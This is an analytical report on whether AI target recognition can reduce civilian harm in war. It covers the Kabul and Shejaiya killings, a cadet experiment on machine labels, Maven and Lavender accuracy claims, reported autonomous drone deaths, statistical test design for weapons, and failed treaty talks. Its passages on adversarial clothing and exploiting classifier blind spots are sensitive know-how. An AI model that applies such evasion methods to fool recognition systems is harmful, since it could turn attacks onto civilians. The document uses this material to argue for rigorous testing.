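CNA has analysed about 2,000 incidents in which military operations harmed civilians, mostly in American and coalition wars since 2001. *Leveraging AI to Mitigate Civilian Harm* (Lewis and Ilachinski, 2022) divides the causes into misidentification and collateral damage. In a misidentification, the attackers aim at civilians they believe are a lawful target. They may misread someone's appearance or behaviour, or follow a fighter's car, lose it among others and strike the wrong one. In collateral damage, they aim at a real target and harm civilians nearby, usually people they had not noticed or who arrived just before the strike.

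American forces in Afghanistan assumed that the civilian harm they caused was collateral damage. CNA found that about half of the cases were misidentifications, which more careful estimates of blast damage could not have prevented. That share applies to harm caused by US forces in Afghanistan, not to all 2,000 incidents. Trabucco and Heller apply the figure too broadly in *Beyond the Ban* when they write that human misidentification caused nearly half of all civilian casualties in the Afghan war.

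CNA's figure is also not an error rate, because CNA collected cases in which civilians were harmed and not the decisions that soldiers got right. Suppose soldiers judge 10,000 people, mistake 20 civilians for targets and kill them, and kill another 20 civilians who were standing near real targets. Misidentification causes half the deaths, but the soldiers misjudged only 0.2 per cent of the people. If they had judged 200 people and caused the same deaths, they would have misjudged 10 per cent.

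In a part of Afghanistan where coalition forces were often attacked, American soldiers saw bareheaded figures holding long objects and concluded that they were armed men. They were girls cutting grass with sickles, who had taken off their headscarves to carry the grass. The soldiers killed one and wounded four, all aged between 6 and 17. Trabucco and Heller link such mistakes to stress, heat, noise, lack of sleep and doing several things at once. Expectation matters too, because gunners are more likely to take an unknown vehicle for an enemy's than for their own side's. In one experiment that Trabucco and Heller cite, people holding a gun were more likely to see a gun in somebody else's hand.

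Poor recognition is only part of the problem, so a perfect classifier would leave much of it unsolved. CNA (2024) lists four general failures behind the incidents: breakdowns in communication and command, poor understanding of the civilian surroundings, bias and false assumptions, and a failure to look for ways to reduce harm.

Armies can also reduce human error by changing their rules and procedures. In the first half of 2005, US forces in Iraq caused more than 500 civilian casualties at checkpoints and around convoys. Many drivers had not understood the warnings, and some took a green laser as a signal to go. Casualties fell substantially after the forces changed their procedures. In Afghanistan, new rules for air strikes and checkpoints reduced civilian harm by 20 per cent within a year, according to Lewis and Ilachinski.

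### The Kabul strike

On 29 August 2021, while American troops were evacuating people from Kabul airport, the US military watched a white Toyota Corolla for eight hours. Its driver, Zemerai Ahmadi, worked for an American aid organisation. The watchers believed he belonged to the Afghan branch of Islamic State and was about to attack the airport. They mistook water containers being loaded into the car for explosives. A drone then struck the car in a courtyard. JURIST's *Military investigation finds US Kabul drone strike caused by errors* (2021) reports that the strike killed three men, including Ahmadi, and seven children.

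The US Air Force's inspector general, Sami Said, investigated. The official fact sheet, *Investigation into 29 Aug CIVCAS in AFG* (2021), attributes the civilian casualties to execution errors, confirmation bias and communication breakdowns, and reports no violation of the law of war. Said told reporters he had no reason to question the original intelligence, according to the defence publisher Janes. The mistake was probably in linking that intelligence to one particular house and car. Once the watchers had made that link, they could see an aid worker's errands over the rest of the day as consistent with it.

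They also failed to see the children. RAND's *Trying to Forestall the Next Civilian Casualty Horror* (2022) explains that children were outside the frame of the drone's video. Said's inquiry also found that a lack of high-resolution video contributed to the mistake, according to Marguiles's *Benchmarks for Reducing Civilian Harm in Armed Conflict* (2025).

We can only speculate about whether software could have prevented the strike. Lewis and Ilachinski suggest a program that warns operators when more people appear near the target, perhaps with an automatic pause. But a detector can't mark a child who is outside the picture. A wider view would include her, but she would take up fewer pixels, and detectors already miss children more often than adults.

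Their other suggestion, a database of places that suggest somebody is harmless, addresses the cause of the error more directly. The car had reportedly stopped at the aid organisation's office that day. American analysts routinely record visits to suspected enemy locations, but had no matching process for places like this office. Such a database might have made the analysts doubt their theory, whereas a program trained to spot suspicious loading of cars might have reinforced their mistake about the water.

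CNA's *Emerging Technologies and Civilian Harm Mitigation* goes much further, identifying 12 pathways to civilian harm and stating that AI could at least partly address every one. The claim is a judgement about possible uses and does not come from replaying the incidents with working software.

### The hostages with a white flag

On 15 December 2023, Israeli soldiers in the Gaza City neighbourhood of Shejaiya killed three Israeli hostages, Yotam Haim, Samer Talalka and Alon Shamriz. The men were shirtless and one was waving a makeshift white flag, according to the army inquiry reported in The Times of Israel's *‘We failed in our mission,’ IDF chief acknowledges*. A soldier with a limited view of them from his position opened fire and killed Talalka and Shamriz.

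Haim fled. CNN (2023) reports that the battalion commander ordered his men to hold fire so that they could identify him. The commander then heard someone shouting for help in Hebrew and called on him to come out. Haim walked towards the troops, but two soldiers had not heard the order to hold fire over the noise of a nearby tank and shot him dead.

Soldiers from the unit said that the first shooter never saw the flag and had been briefed that the whole area was a combat zone, according to Israel National News. The outlet also cites a report that the hostages had left a sign asking for rescue, but that the battalion that took over that morning did not know about it. These details come from the shooter's comrades and the press, so they are less reliable than the inquiry's findings.

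The army's preliminary report on the shooting concluded that the soldiers had broken their rules of engagement, according to OPB's *Israel’s military says hostages waved a white flag before being killed* (2023). The chief of the general staff, Herzi Halevi, later said that the deaths could have been prevented. But he found no malice and said that the soldiers had acted correctly as they understood events at that moment, according to Rios's *Israeli military report reveals new failures in mission*. A soldier can sincerely believe that he is under threat and still fail to make the checks his orders require.

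The reported causes do not include software. The inquiry used aerial footage to establish what happened, so in theory a program could have recognised the flag from the air and warned the troops. But the warning would have had to reach the right soldier within seconds, where two men could not hear their commander.

### Should a machine only have to beat a soldier?

Trabucco and Heller complain that both sides in the debate over autonomous weapons claim to compare machines with soldiers, then discuss only the machines. They propose doing it properly:

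1. Break a legal rule down into the separate mental tasks it requires.
2. Measure how well machines perform each task now.
3. Estimate how much the machines will improve.
4. Measure how well soldiers perform the same tasks.
5. Find out whether soldiers can improve.
6. Map the situations in which each does better.

For a parked lorry, the tasks are to recognise that it is a vehicle, then that it is a lorry rather than a tank, then that it is civilian, and finally that it carries building supplies rather than ammunition. For the girls with sickles, the tasks include recognising that their clothes are ordinary, that they are cutting grass and that the tools are sickles. Trabucco and Heller expect machines to eventually outperform soldiers in at least some situations, because machines do not tire and do not need to shoot first to save themselves.

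The proposed research would be worth doing, but their forecast rests on weaker evidence. One example they give is a security system that identifies weapons with nearly 95 per cent accuracy as people walk through a doorway, which is far easier than identifying weapons from above a field. They also write that a machine would not assume people are hostile just because it expects to find an enemy. But a classifier trained where most people are fighters can learn that assumption and apply it in a village where the proportion of fighters is different. They also treat soldiers' mental limits as more or less fixed, but casualties in Iraq and Afghanistan fell because of changes to the situations in which soldiers had to decide.

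*Bombs, Bots, and the Principle of Distinction*, by Nathan Wood, argues that the legal duty to distinguish soldiers from civilians binds the people who attack, so a weapon's weaknesses limit where they may use it. Wood thinks critics are wrong to ask whether a weapon can itself make the distinction, since rifles and grenades cannot. An anti-tank weapon that confuses tanks with excavators may be lawful where there are no excavators and unlawful on the edge of a town. Wood adds that human soldiers cannot pick out irregular fighters either when nobody is fighting. They often have to wait until someone takes a direct part in hostilities, and he thinks a machine could often follow the same rule.

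Wood is right that a high error rate does not make every use of a weapon unlawful. But his argument works only if the commander knows in advance what errors to expect, and he describes them as fairly predictable. Detectors that found three quarters of people in clear pictures found almost none in simulated dusk. A commander who knew only the result for clear pictures could follow Wood's reasoning and still use the weapon in the wrong place. For weapons aimed at people, his argument therefore depends on test results that armies have not published.

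### Why the average can mislead

Even if a machine makes fewer mistakes than soldiers on average, its mistakes may be harder to catch. Suppose 200 farmers carry hoes, and soldiers mistake a hoe for a rifle 10 per cent of the time, while a program does so 5 per cent of the time. The soldiers misjudge 20 farmers and the program 10. If a second soldier checks each case before anyone fires, judging independently and with the same error rate, he repeats only 2 of the 20 mistakes. A second copy of the program, given the same picture, repeats all 10. Those 10 farmers may all be in one valley, where people use a type of hoe that was missing from the training data.

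Real soldiers do not judge independently either, because they share briefings, rumours and fears, as the troops in Shejaiya probably did. Engineers can also send a correction to every copy of a program after a mistake, while a warning known to one battalion may never reach the next. But they have to discover the mistake first, and a drone that destroys itself along with its target may leave little evidence.

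Another objection is that a commander can question a soldier on the spot about what he saw and notice if he hesitates, while a conventional detector gives only a score. This objection is weaker now that vision-language models can answer questions about a picture. However, the answer comes from the same model processing the same pixels, and these models have been poor at predicting their own visual weaknesses.

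Machines also fail where a person would not. Few sentries would ignore a cardboard box moving towards them, and a person can still see someone whose printed shirt hides him from a detector. Such failures are hard to anticipate because commanders judge how easy a task is by their own experience. CNA's 2018 report draws a warning from a study in which early self-driving cars crashed five times as often as ordinary cars. The self-driving cars were never at fault, but they crashed more because they obeyed the rules of the road without anticipating other people's bad driving. A weapon could likewise follow its legal rules and still do more harm than a soldier would.

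### What happens when software advises a soldier

Many proposals have a person decide whether to fire and use software to label what is on the screen. The main worry is automation bias, a tendency to trust a computer too much, which can lead people to act on a wrong label or fail to act because no label appears.

Boshuijzen-van Burken, Baker and colleagues (2026), in *The Influence of Vision AI on Ethical Decision-Making in Military Contexts*, tested whether machine advice helps officer cadets decide when to shoot, in a study for the Australian Army. Each cadet played a gunner protecting soldiers on a reconnaissance mission from 500 metres away. Civilians in the area also carried weapons, so the orders were to fire only after positively identifying hostile intent. Each cadet watched 12 clips of about 20 seconds in which somebody appeared and produced a rifle, a gun, a camera or a phone. The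 screen showed a correct label, a wrong label or none; the researchers added the labels themselves to imitate software. The right decision was to shoot anyone who produced a firearm and spare everyone else.

In the first round, 54 cadets saw clear video, and the labels had no significant effect. The researchers suspected that the weapons had been too easy to see, so they darkened and blurred the clips for 27 other cadets. The labels still had no significant effect.

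| Result | Clear video, 54 cadets | Blurred video, 27 cadets |
|---|---|---|
| All decisions that were correct | 77.6% | 69.4% |
| Decisions to shoot that were correct | 68.9% | 62.8% |
| Decisions to hold fire that were correct | 96.1% | 86.0% |
| Estimated chance of a correct decision, person with rifle | 93.7% | 87.3% |
| Estimated chance of a correct decision, person with camera | 32.1% | 19.6% |

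The last two rows are for a person in military clothing with a wrong label on the screen. Cadets facing the camera usually fired, perhaps because of its unusual shape.

The paper nevertheless concludes that cadets hesitated to pull the trigger. It treats 68.9 per cent as their success rate when shooting was right, and 96.1 per cent as their success rate when holding fire was right. But according to the chart's caption, the results are sorted by what the cadets decided, which fits the other figures better. If armed and unarmed people appeared equally often, the paper's interpretation would give an overall score of 82.5 per cent instead of 77.6. If the caption is correct, 31 per cent of the shots in clear video, and 37 per cent in blurred video, were at people holding a camera or a phone.

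Most cadets felt sure of their decisions even when they were wrong, and they felt surer with the blurred video. This overconfidence is a different danger from automation bias. A correct label could have helped a cadet who mistook a camera for a rifle, but only if he was willing to doubt what he thought he saw.

The result does not prove that labels have no effect, because the experiment could have missed sizeable effects. In the blurred rifle clips, the estimated chance of a correct decision was 87 per cent with a wrong label and 70 per cent with none, and even that gap was not statistically significant. The cadets also had good reason to ignore the labels, which were wrong as often as they were right. Many said they stopped trusting the labels after the first mistake. Users of a system that was right 95 per cent of the time would have far fewer occasions to doubt it.

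The cadets' own accounts suggest that they relied on the labels more when they could see less. With blurred video, 38 per cent said that correct labels had helped them, and 45 per cent said that wrong ones had affected their decisions badly. They also had 20 unhurried seconds, and some complained that the clips lacked urgency. Boshuijzen-van Burken and colleagues call for harder and more ambiguous scenarios, and note that such systems have had little empirical testing. Their earlier pilot study suggested that labels influence moral decisions, but the larger experiments did not confirm this. How far soldiers over-rely on a good target-recognition system under pressure is therefore still unclear.

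### What a second look can correct

Human review is best at catching mistakes that are obvious in the picture. A reviewer can see that a "fighter" is a scarecrow, that a detector has ignored a man in a patterned shirt, or that a roof has a red cross on it. A person would often not have made these mistakes, so a human and a machine together can do better than either alone.

A human reviewer, like a classifier, cannot recover information that the image does not contain. Suppose, using invented numbers, that a system wrongly labels 100 civilians as fighters. A careful person could see the mistake in 60 cases, but in the other 40 the image looks just as it would if the label were right. A reviewer who has plenty of time and catches 90 per cent of the visible mistakes corrects 54 and leaves 46. A reviewer who has three seconds and catches half of them leaves 70. Even one who caught every visible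 mistake would leave 40.

More time helps only if it brings new evidence. The watchers in Kabul had eight hours and spent much of that time collecting images that seemed to confirm what they already believed. In Shejaiya, the commander began to correct the mistake when he heard a voice speaking Hebrew, which he would not have heard on a silent video. A reviewer far from the scene needs something similar, such as a second camera, a list of aid workers' vehicles, or a colleague who has not been told what the reviewer thinks he saw.

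Lewis and Ilachinski describe a helicopter crew in a similar position, who saw two people digging in a road that military vehicles often used, apparently to bury a bomb. The crew did not need to attack at once, so they flew round to look from another side and saw that the two were children.

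## What has been measured in war, and what would an adequate test show?

Armies have published very little about how often the machines they use mistake protected people for targets. The public figures come from officials, manufacturers, unnamed soldiers and reporters. None of them measures how often a machine fails to recognise civilians, the wounded or people who are surrendering.

### Maven's accuracy figures

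Project Maven began in 2017 as an American attempt to search drone video with computer vision. The current version, the Maven Smart System, combines satellite pictures, video, radar and other data to suggest targets, and people decide whether to attack them. Every US combatant command uses it, according to Katrina Manson, a Bloomberg reporter whom Tech Policy Press interviewed about her book on the project.

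The oldest accuracy figure, about 80 per cent, dates from a week after the first combat trials began. Trajectory Magazine's *Operationalizing Project Maven* repeats it from the news site Defense One, so it is second-hand at best. It combines results for people, vehicles and buildings, so it does not show how accurately the program recognised people. A program that recognised 95 of 100 buildings, 90 of 100 vehicles and only 55 of 100 people would score 80 per cent.

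A later figure is more useful because it includes a human comparison. Bloomberg reported in 2024 that Maven identified objects correctly about 60 per cent of the time in tests, while analysts working with the US Army's 18th Airborne Corps were right 84 per cent of the time. Maven's training data came largely from deserts, and it did worse elsewhere. Airwars, a group that records civilian harm, adds that snow, dense foliage and decoys hinder the system, and that even in deserts its accuracy can drop when weather changes the landscape. But these figures do not separate people from other objects, and the software has changed since.

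The newer figures are for speed. According to Manson, as reported by GZERO Media (2026), the system could process about 1,000 targets a day before it used language models and 5,000 afterwards. At the higher rate, if one target in 100 were wrong, reviewers would have 50 mistakes to catch every day. Shoker and Dorsey, in *Testing the Limits*, cite a Defense Department claim that an AI assistant cut the time needed to validate information about civilians by 97 per cent in an Army exercise. Nobody outside the department has verified this, and a faster check is not necessarily a better one. On a Carnegie Endowment podcast, Jon Bateman complained that the government will not tell the public whether its military AI works at all.

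Even a full set of accuracy figures would leave out some fatal mistakes. The New York Times (2026) reported that investigators examined whether AI or other software was to blame for a February 2026 strike on a school in Minab, Iran. Semafor's sources in *Humans — not AI — are to blame for deadly Iran school strike* blame people who relied on outdated information. Satellite pictures showed new walls and a separate entrance, but reviewers who did not have those pictures had little reason to doubt that the site was military. A perfect person detector would not have helped, because the mistake was in the records.

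### Lavender's 10 per cent

Lavender is a database and has no camera. The Israeli outlets +972 Magazine and Local Call described it in April 2024, citing six unnamed intelligence officers. According to them, it used surveillance data to rate how likely people in Gaza were to belong to the armed wings of Hamas or Islamic Jihad, and at its peak it had marked 37,000 people as suspected members. Officers checked a sample of several hundred and judged about 90 per cent of the markings correct. The Israeli army denied using AI to identify militants and described the system as a tool for cross-checking intelligence.

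This evidence is better than Maven's 80 per cent figure in one respect, because somebody reportedly compared the output with other information. But the witnesses are anonymous, and the checkers may have used intelligence with the same faults. The checkers also looked for affiliation, which is not enough to make someone a lawful target under the ICRC's guidance.

The 10 per cent is the share of marked people who were wrongly marked, so for 37,000 marked people it would mean 3,700 mistakes. Gaza had about 2.2 million inhabitants, nearly all of them civilians, so the false alarm rate, which is the share of civilians wrongly marked, would be under 0.2 per cent. An army could choose to publish only the smaller figure, although both would describe the same list.

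Shoker and Dorsey cite reports that some soldiers had only 20 seconds to validate a target. At that speed, one person could review the whole list in about 206 hours.

### Two reports of autonomous killing

In June 2026, New Scientist reported that fully autonomous drones had killed Russian soldiers in a Ukrainian test in mid-2024. The only source is Alexander Kokhanovskyy, the head of a Ukrainian drone company, who spoke at a press event organised by Ukraine's embassy in London. Sari summarises his account in *Autonomous Lethal Drones*. Ten quadcopters flew towards the front near Bakhmut, and an onboard model then searched a set zone, identified targets and attacked them. The drones had no data link and sent no video, and no Ukrainians were in the area.

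*AI Is Killing Autonomously. Time for New Rules* (Castellanos-Jankiewicz, 2026) reports that at least two soldiers died. This does not give an error rate, because nobody has published how many people the drones flew past, or whether anyone was wounded or had raised his hands. Kokhanovskyy also has a commercial interest in selling drones. Sari, a law professor, advises treating the story with caution and finds it odd that anyone would test a weapon without collecting data, or use live warheads when a harmless payload would have shown the same abilities.

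If the story is true, the operators may have distinguished soldiers from civilians themselves, by choosing a place that civilians had left. Sari points out that the drones still had to recognise soldiers who were hors de combat. If they could not, using them may have broken the no-survivors rule even if nobody in the field tried to surrender.

The deaths in Zaporizhzhia in July 2026 are better documented, but they show even less about how well machines recognise people. Castellanos-Jankiewicz, citing The New York Times, describes a Russian drone that resembled a small model aeroplane. Its operators had programmed it to destroy propane tanks at a petrol station, but it failed to clear a building and exploded near sheltering civilians, killing three. Forensic analysis found no link to an operator, and found that a commercially available Nvidia chip had steered the drone.

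The drone was apparently searching for tanks, and it may simply have flown badly. It is also unclear whether the operators assigned it those particular tanks as targets or only gave it a type of object to search for. This matters because the definition of an autonomous weapon system in the ICRC's position paper excludes weapons that only navigate by themselves or lock on to a target chosen in advance.

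### What the rules ask for

Article 36 of Additional Protocol I requires a state that develops or acquires a new weapon to determine whether international law would prohibit its use in some or all circumstances. The state conducts this review itself, and Article 36 does not set a maximum error rate or require the state to publish the result.

The ICRC argues that reviewers must be able to predict how the weapon will behave in its normal or expected use. It also wants a new review whenever a change, such as further machine learning, affects how the weapon selects or attacks targets. Moving an unchanged weapon from a desert to a snowfield would not obviously trigger a new review, although the old one may not help predict how the weapon will behave in snow.

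The US Defense Department has more detailed rules in Directive 3000.09, which it revised in January 2023. Autonomous weapons must undergo realistic testing and work as expected against adversaries who adapt and take countermeasures. If a weapon cannot complete an attack within the area, time and other limits its commander intended, it must break off or request further instructions. Senior officials must approve most weapons that would select human targets by themselves, once before development and again before fielding, though the deputy secretary can waive these approvals for urgent military need.

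These requirements are demanding as written, but the directive does not prescribe a test for recognising surrender, wounds or civilian status, or set an acceptable error rate. A developer could meet the testing requirement with thousands of trials on armed men and none on people who had stopped fighting. Just Security has published the same complaint about protective emblems.

Shoker and Dorsey extend the criticism to software that only advises people. AI companies decide most of their own safety tests, and international law is not used to determine whether a model is safe enough to sell. The government is also less able to do its own checks, since the Pentagon's Civilian Protection Center of Excellence shrank from roughly 40 staff to nine during 2025.

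International drafts have been moving towards requiring tests. The text that government experts discussed in Geneva in summer 2026 called for tests in realistic and variable environments and for "adequately" reliable selection of targets, according to the ICRC's *Working paper submitted to the CCW Group of Governmental Experts* (2026). The text did not specify what level of reliability would be adequate.

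### How many clean trials are enough?

Suppose a system wrongly attacks a share p of the protected people it encounters. If the trials are independent, the chance that it makes no mistake in n of them is

(1 − p)ⁿ

A tester who has seen n clean trials wants to know how large p could be before such a run became unlikely, which by convention means a chance below 5 per cent. Setting the expression equal to 0.05 and taking logarithms gives n × ln(1 − p) = ln 0.05, which is about −3. For small p, ln(1 − p) is almost exactly −p, so

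95% upper bound on p ≈ 3 ÷ n

Statisticians call this the rule of three. For a limit of 0.1 per cent, it gives 3 ÷ 0.001 = 3,000 trials without a mistake. Each mistake raises the number of trials needed.

| Mistakes found | Trials needed to show a rate below 1% | Trials needed to show a rate below 0.1% |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 300 | 3,000 |
| 1 | 475 | 4,750 |
| 2 | 630 | 6,300 |
| 5 | 1,050 | 10,500 |

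The zero-mistake test is hard to pass. A system with a true error rate of 0.05 per cent, half the maximum allowed, would complete 3,000 trials without a mistake only 22 per cent of the time. Allowing two mistakes in 6,300 trials would raise its chance of passing to 39 per cent. Developers therefore have a strong incentive to repeat a failed test until they pass, which would make the result meaningless unless they report every attempt.

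The bound also applies only to the mix of people in the test. If 2,900 of the 3,000 trials show farmers walking and 100 show soldiers surrendering, a result with no errors puts the overall error rate below 0.1 per cent, but the rate for surrendering soldiers could still be as high as 3 per cent.

Repeated clips of the same person are worth much less than clips of different people. Suppose 30 actors each appear in 100 clips. If the system always gave the same answer for the same actor, the 3,000 clips would amount to 30 trials, and the bound would be about 10 per cent. In less extreme cases, statisticians use

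effective trials = clips ÷ (1 + (m − 1) × ρ)

where m is the number of clips per actor and ρ measures how alike the results for one actor are, from 0 to 1. With m = 100 and ρ = 0.2, the 3,000 clips are worth about 144 independent trials, and the bound is 2.1 per cent. A test without mistakes gives no way to estimate ρ, so a careful tester would use as many different people as possible.

### Why the result expires

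The calculation assumes that the people in the trials are a random sample of those the weapon will encounter, which is no longer true in a new theatre. Suppose the true error rate is 0.1 per cent in the tested conditions but 20 per cent in snow, and snow covers the ground in a tenth of encounters. The overall rate is then 0.9 × 0.1 + 0.1 × 20 = 2.09 per cent, about 21 times the rate in the tested conditions. Another 10,000 trials without snow would not reveal the higher error rate.

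Opponents look for weaknesses on purpose, so a failure that is rare in random trials can become common in war. Suppose a system fails on one appearance in 10,000, perhaps a certain jacket worn with a certain hat. A test of 3,000 random trials would miss this weakness 74 per cent of the time. That would hardly matter if people dressed at random, but once fighters discover that the jacket and hat make the system ignore them, they can all wear both. If the combination instead makes the system label its wearer a fighter, anyone who wants the enemy to kill civilians can give them the clothes. This can happen quickly. In the clothing experiments, a defence that stopped one printed outfit failed on most frames of the next.

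A test result should therefore state the region, season, sensor, height and software version it applies to, and should expire when any of these changes or when opponents find a new way to fool the system. The full test need not be repeated each time. A few hundred new trials could show whether the error rate has risen to several per cent, though not whether it is still below 0.1 per cent.

### An adequate test

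The test should report separate results for each protected category. The table at the start of the report lists eight, so 3,000 trials for each would make 24,000. At two minutes a trial, that is 800 hours of filming, which is feasible for a large army. Finding enough different people would be harder, particularly children and people who are really unconscious. For those groups, the testers may have to accept a looser bound and say so, or forbid using the weapon where it is likely to encounter them.

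Each trial should record whether and when the weapon would have struck. As Sari's point about harmless payloads suggests, the drones could fly their normal attack paths without warheads. That would test the detector, tracker, classifier and decision rule together, under the time pressure of a real approach. The actors should lie in furrows, stand behind walls, and wear helmets and dull clothes. They should sometimes surrender with only one arm raised, or too late for a slow system to react. Many trials should pair a surrender with a hostile act that looks nearly the same.

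Nobody in the test should appear in the training data, and the testers should also keep whole villages, types of clothing and seasons out of it. They should keep the test footage secret from the developer, because a system trained on it can pass without having learned anything general.

A separate team should play the opponent, with a copy of the weapon and several weeks to study it. The team would try to make the weapon spare armed fighters and attack protected people. After each round, the developer could change the software and the team would try again. The useful result is the error rate after the last round, when the team has had time to respond to the final version.

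The test must also measure how often the system abstains, since a system that never attacks anyone makes no wrongful attacks. Suppose one version attacks 900 of 1,000 fighters and 9 of 3,000 protected people, while a more cautious version attacks 300 fighters and no protected people. The upper bound on the rate of wrongful attacks is about 0.5 per cent for the first version and 0.1 per cent for the second. An army that reports only the error rate hides how many fighters the system fails to attack, and a commander who finds that number too high may loosen the threshold without repeating the test.

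Finally, soldiers should judge the same scenes. One group should see only the drone's video, for the same length of time as the machine, to show whether the software interprets it better than a person does. Another group should watch from where an infantryman would stand, because the weapon might replace him. If soldiers wrongly attacked 2 per cent of protected people and the machine 1 per cent, the testers would need about 2,300 trials for each to have an 80 per cent chance of detecting the difference.

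Shoker and Dorsey argue that tests of systems that advise people should cover the model, data, screen, operators, command structure and pace of work together. They are right, as Minab illustrates. Tests should include outdated records and a realistic queue of targets, and they should measure what the operators decide.

No staged test can reproduce the fear and confusion of a battle. An army could partly make up for this by running the software in the background on drones that people control, recording what it would have done, and comparing that with what investigators later establish. This isn't possible with drones that send back no video, like those reportedly used near Bakhmut.

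### Forbid such weapons, or test them?

The ICRC does not want to rely on testing for weapons that target people. Laurent Gisel told Al-Monitor (2026) that it is asking for a ban on autonomous weapons that target people directly and on those whose effects their operators cannot adequately predict. It would allow other autonomous weapons to strike only objects that are military by nature, such as tanks and warships, with limits on time, area and number of strikes, and would keep them away from civilians.

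It argues that legal protection depends on context and can change within seconds, and it warns that such weapons could spread to police forces and criminals. It also draws on the history of landmines, which states tried to restrict in 1980 and 1996 before most of them banned the anti-personnel kind in 1997.

The ban would not depend on a measured error rate, and the ICRC has ethical objections that no test could resolve. If a weapon passed a test like the one above, the legal argument for the ban would be weaker, at least for the places and conditions tested. No published result comes close to showing that a weapon can pass such a test.

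The proposal also has gaps. It would not cover Maven or Lavender, since the ICRC's paper leaves out software that advises people. A ban on targeting people would not have covered the Zaporizhzhia drone, whose target was an object. The restriction to military objects would have covered it if the drone counts as autonomous, but the experts had removed that restriction from their draft by August.

Other governments prefer to regulate how armies test and use these weapons. Australia, Britain, the United States and several allies proposed principles and good practices to the Geneva talks in 2022. A non-binding declaration that the United States launched in 2023 calls for rigorous testing within well-defined uses. This approach would allow a weapon that made fewer mistakes than soldiers. But each army judges its own tests, and outsiders cannot see whether a good result came from a test with 3,000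 people or with 30.

States tried to settle the next step in November 2026, at the Seventh Review Conference of the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons, a treaty with 128 parties. *98 States support a legally binding instrument on autonomous weapons*, published by the campaign group Stop Killer Robots, gives the number of supporters halfway through the week. But the conference works by consensus, so a single state can block a decision.

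*Russia and the United States block legal rules on AI weapons* (Løvold, 2026) gives a detailed account from the treaty supporters' side. Early in the week, a majority backed a proposal to negotiate a binding protocol by 2028. By about 2 a.m. on Saturday, the text called only for negotiating "an instrument, including prohibitions and restrictions". Russia reportedly objected to the word "negotiate" and to the prohibitions. An hour and a half later both had been removed, and states finally agreed to "elaborate, by consensus, an instrument" whose content and legal force remain open.

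*Geneva talks on autonomous weapons end with minimal consensus* (Ziegler, 2026) also reports that diplomats could not agree on a mandate to negotiate binding rules. The ICRC (2026) said it regretted the failure, and on 3 December it published another call for a ban, *Machines should not make life and death decisions* (2026), on its law and policy blog.

Løvold expects states that want binding rules to pursue them elsewhere. Supporters of the landmine ban did so in the 1990s and got their treaty without Russian or American agreement, but neither country has joined it.
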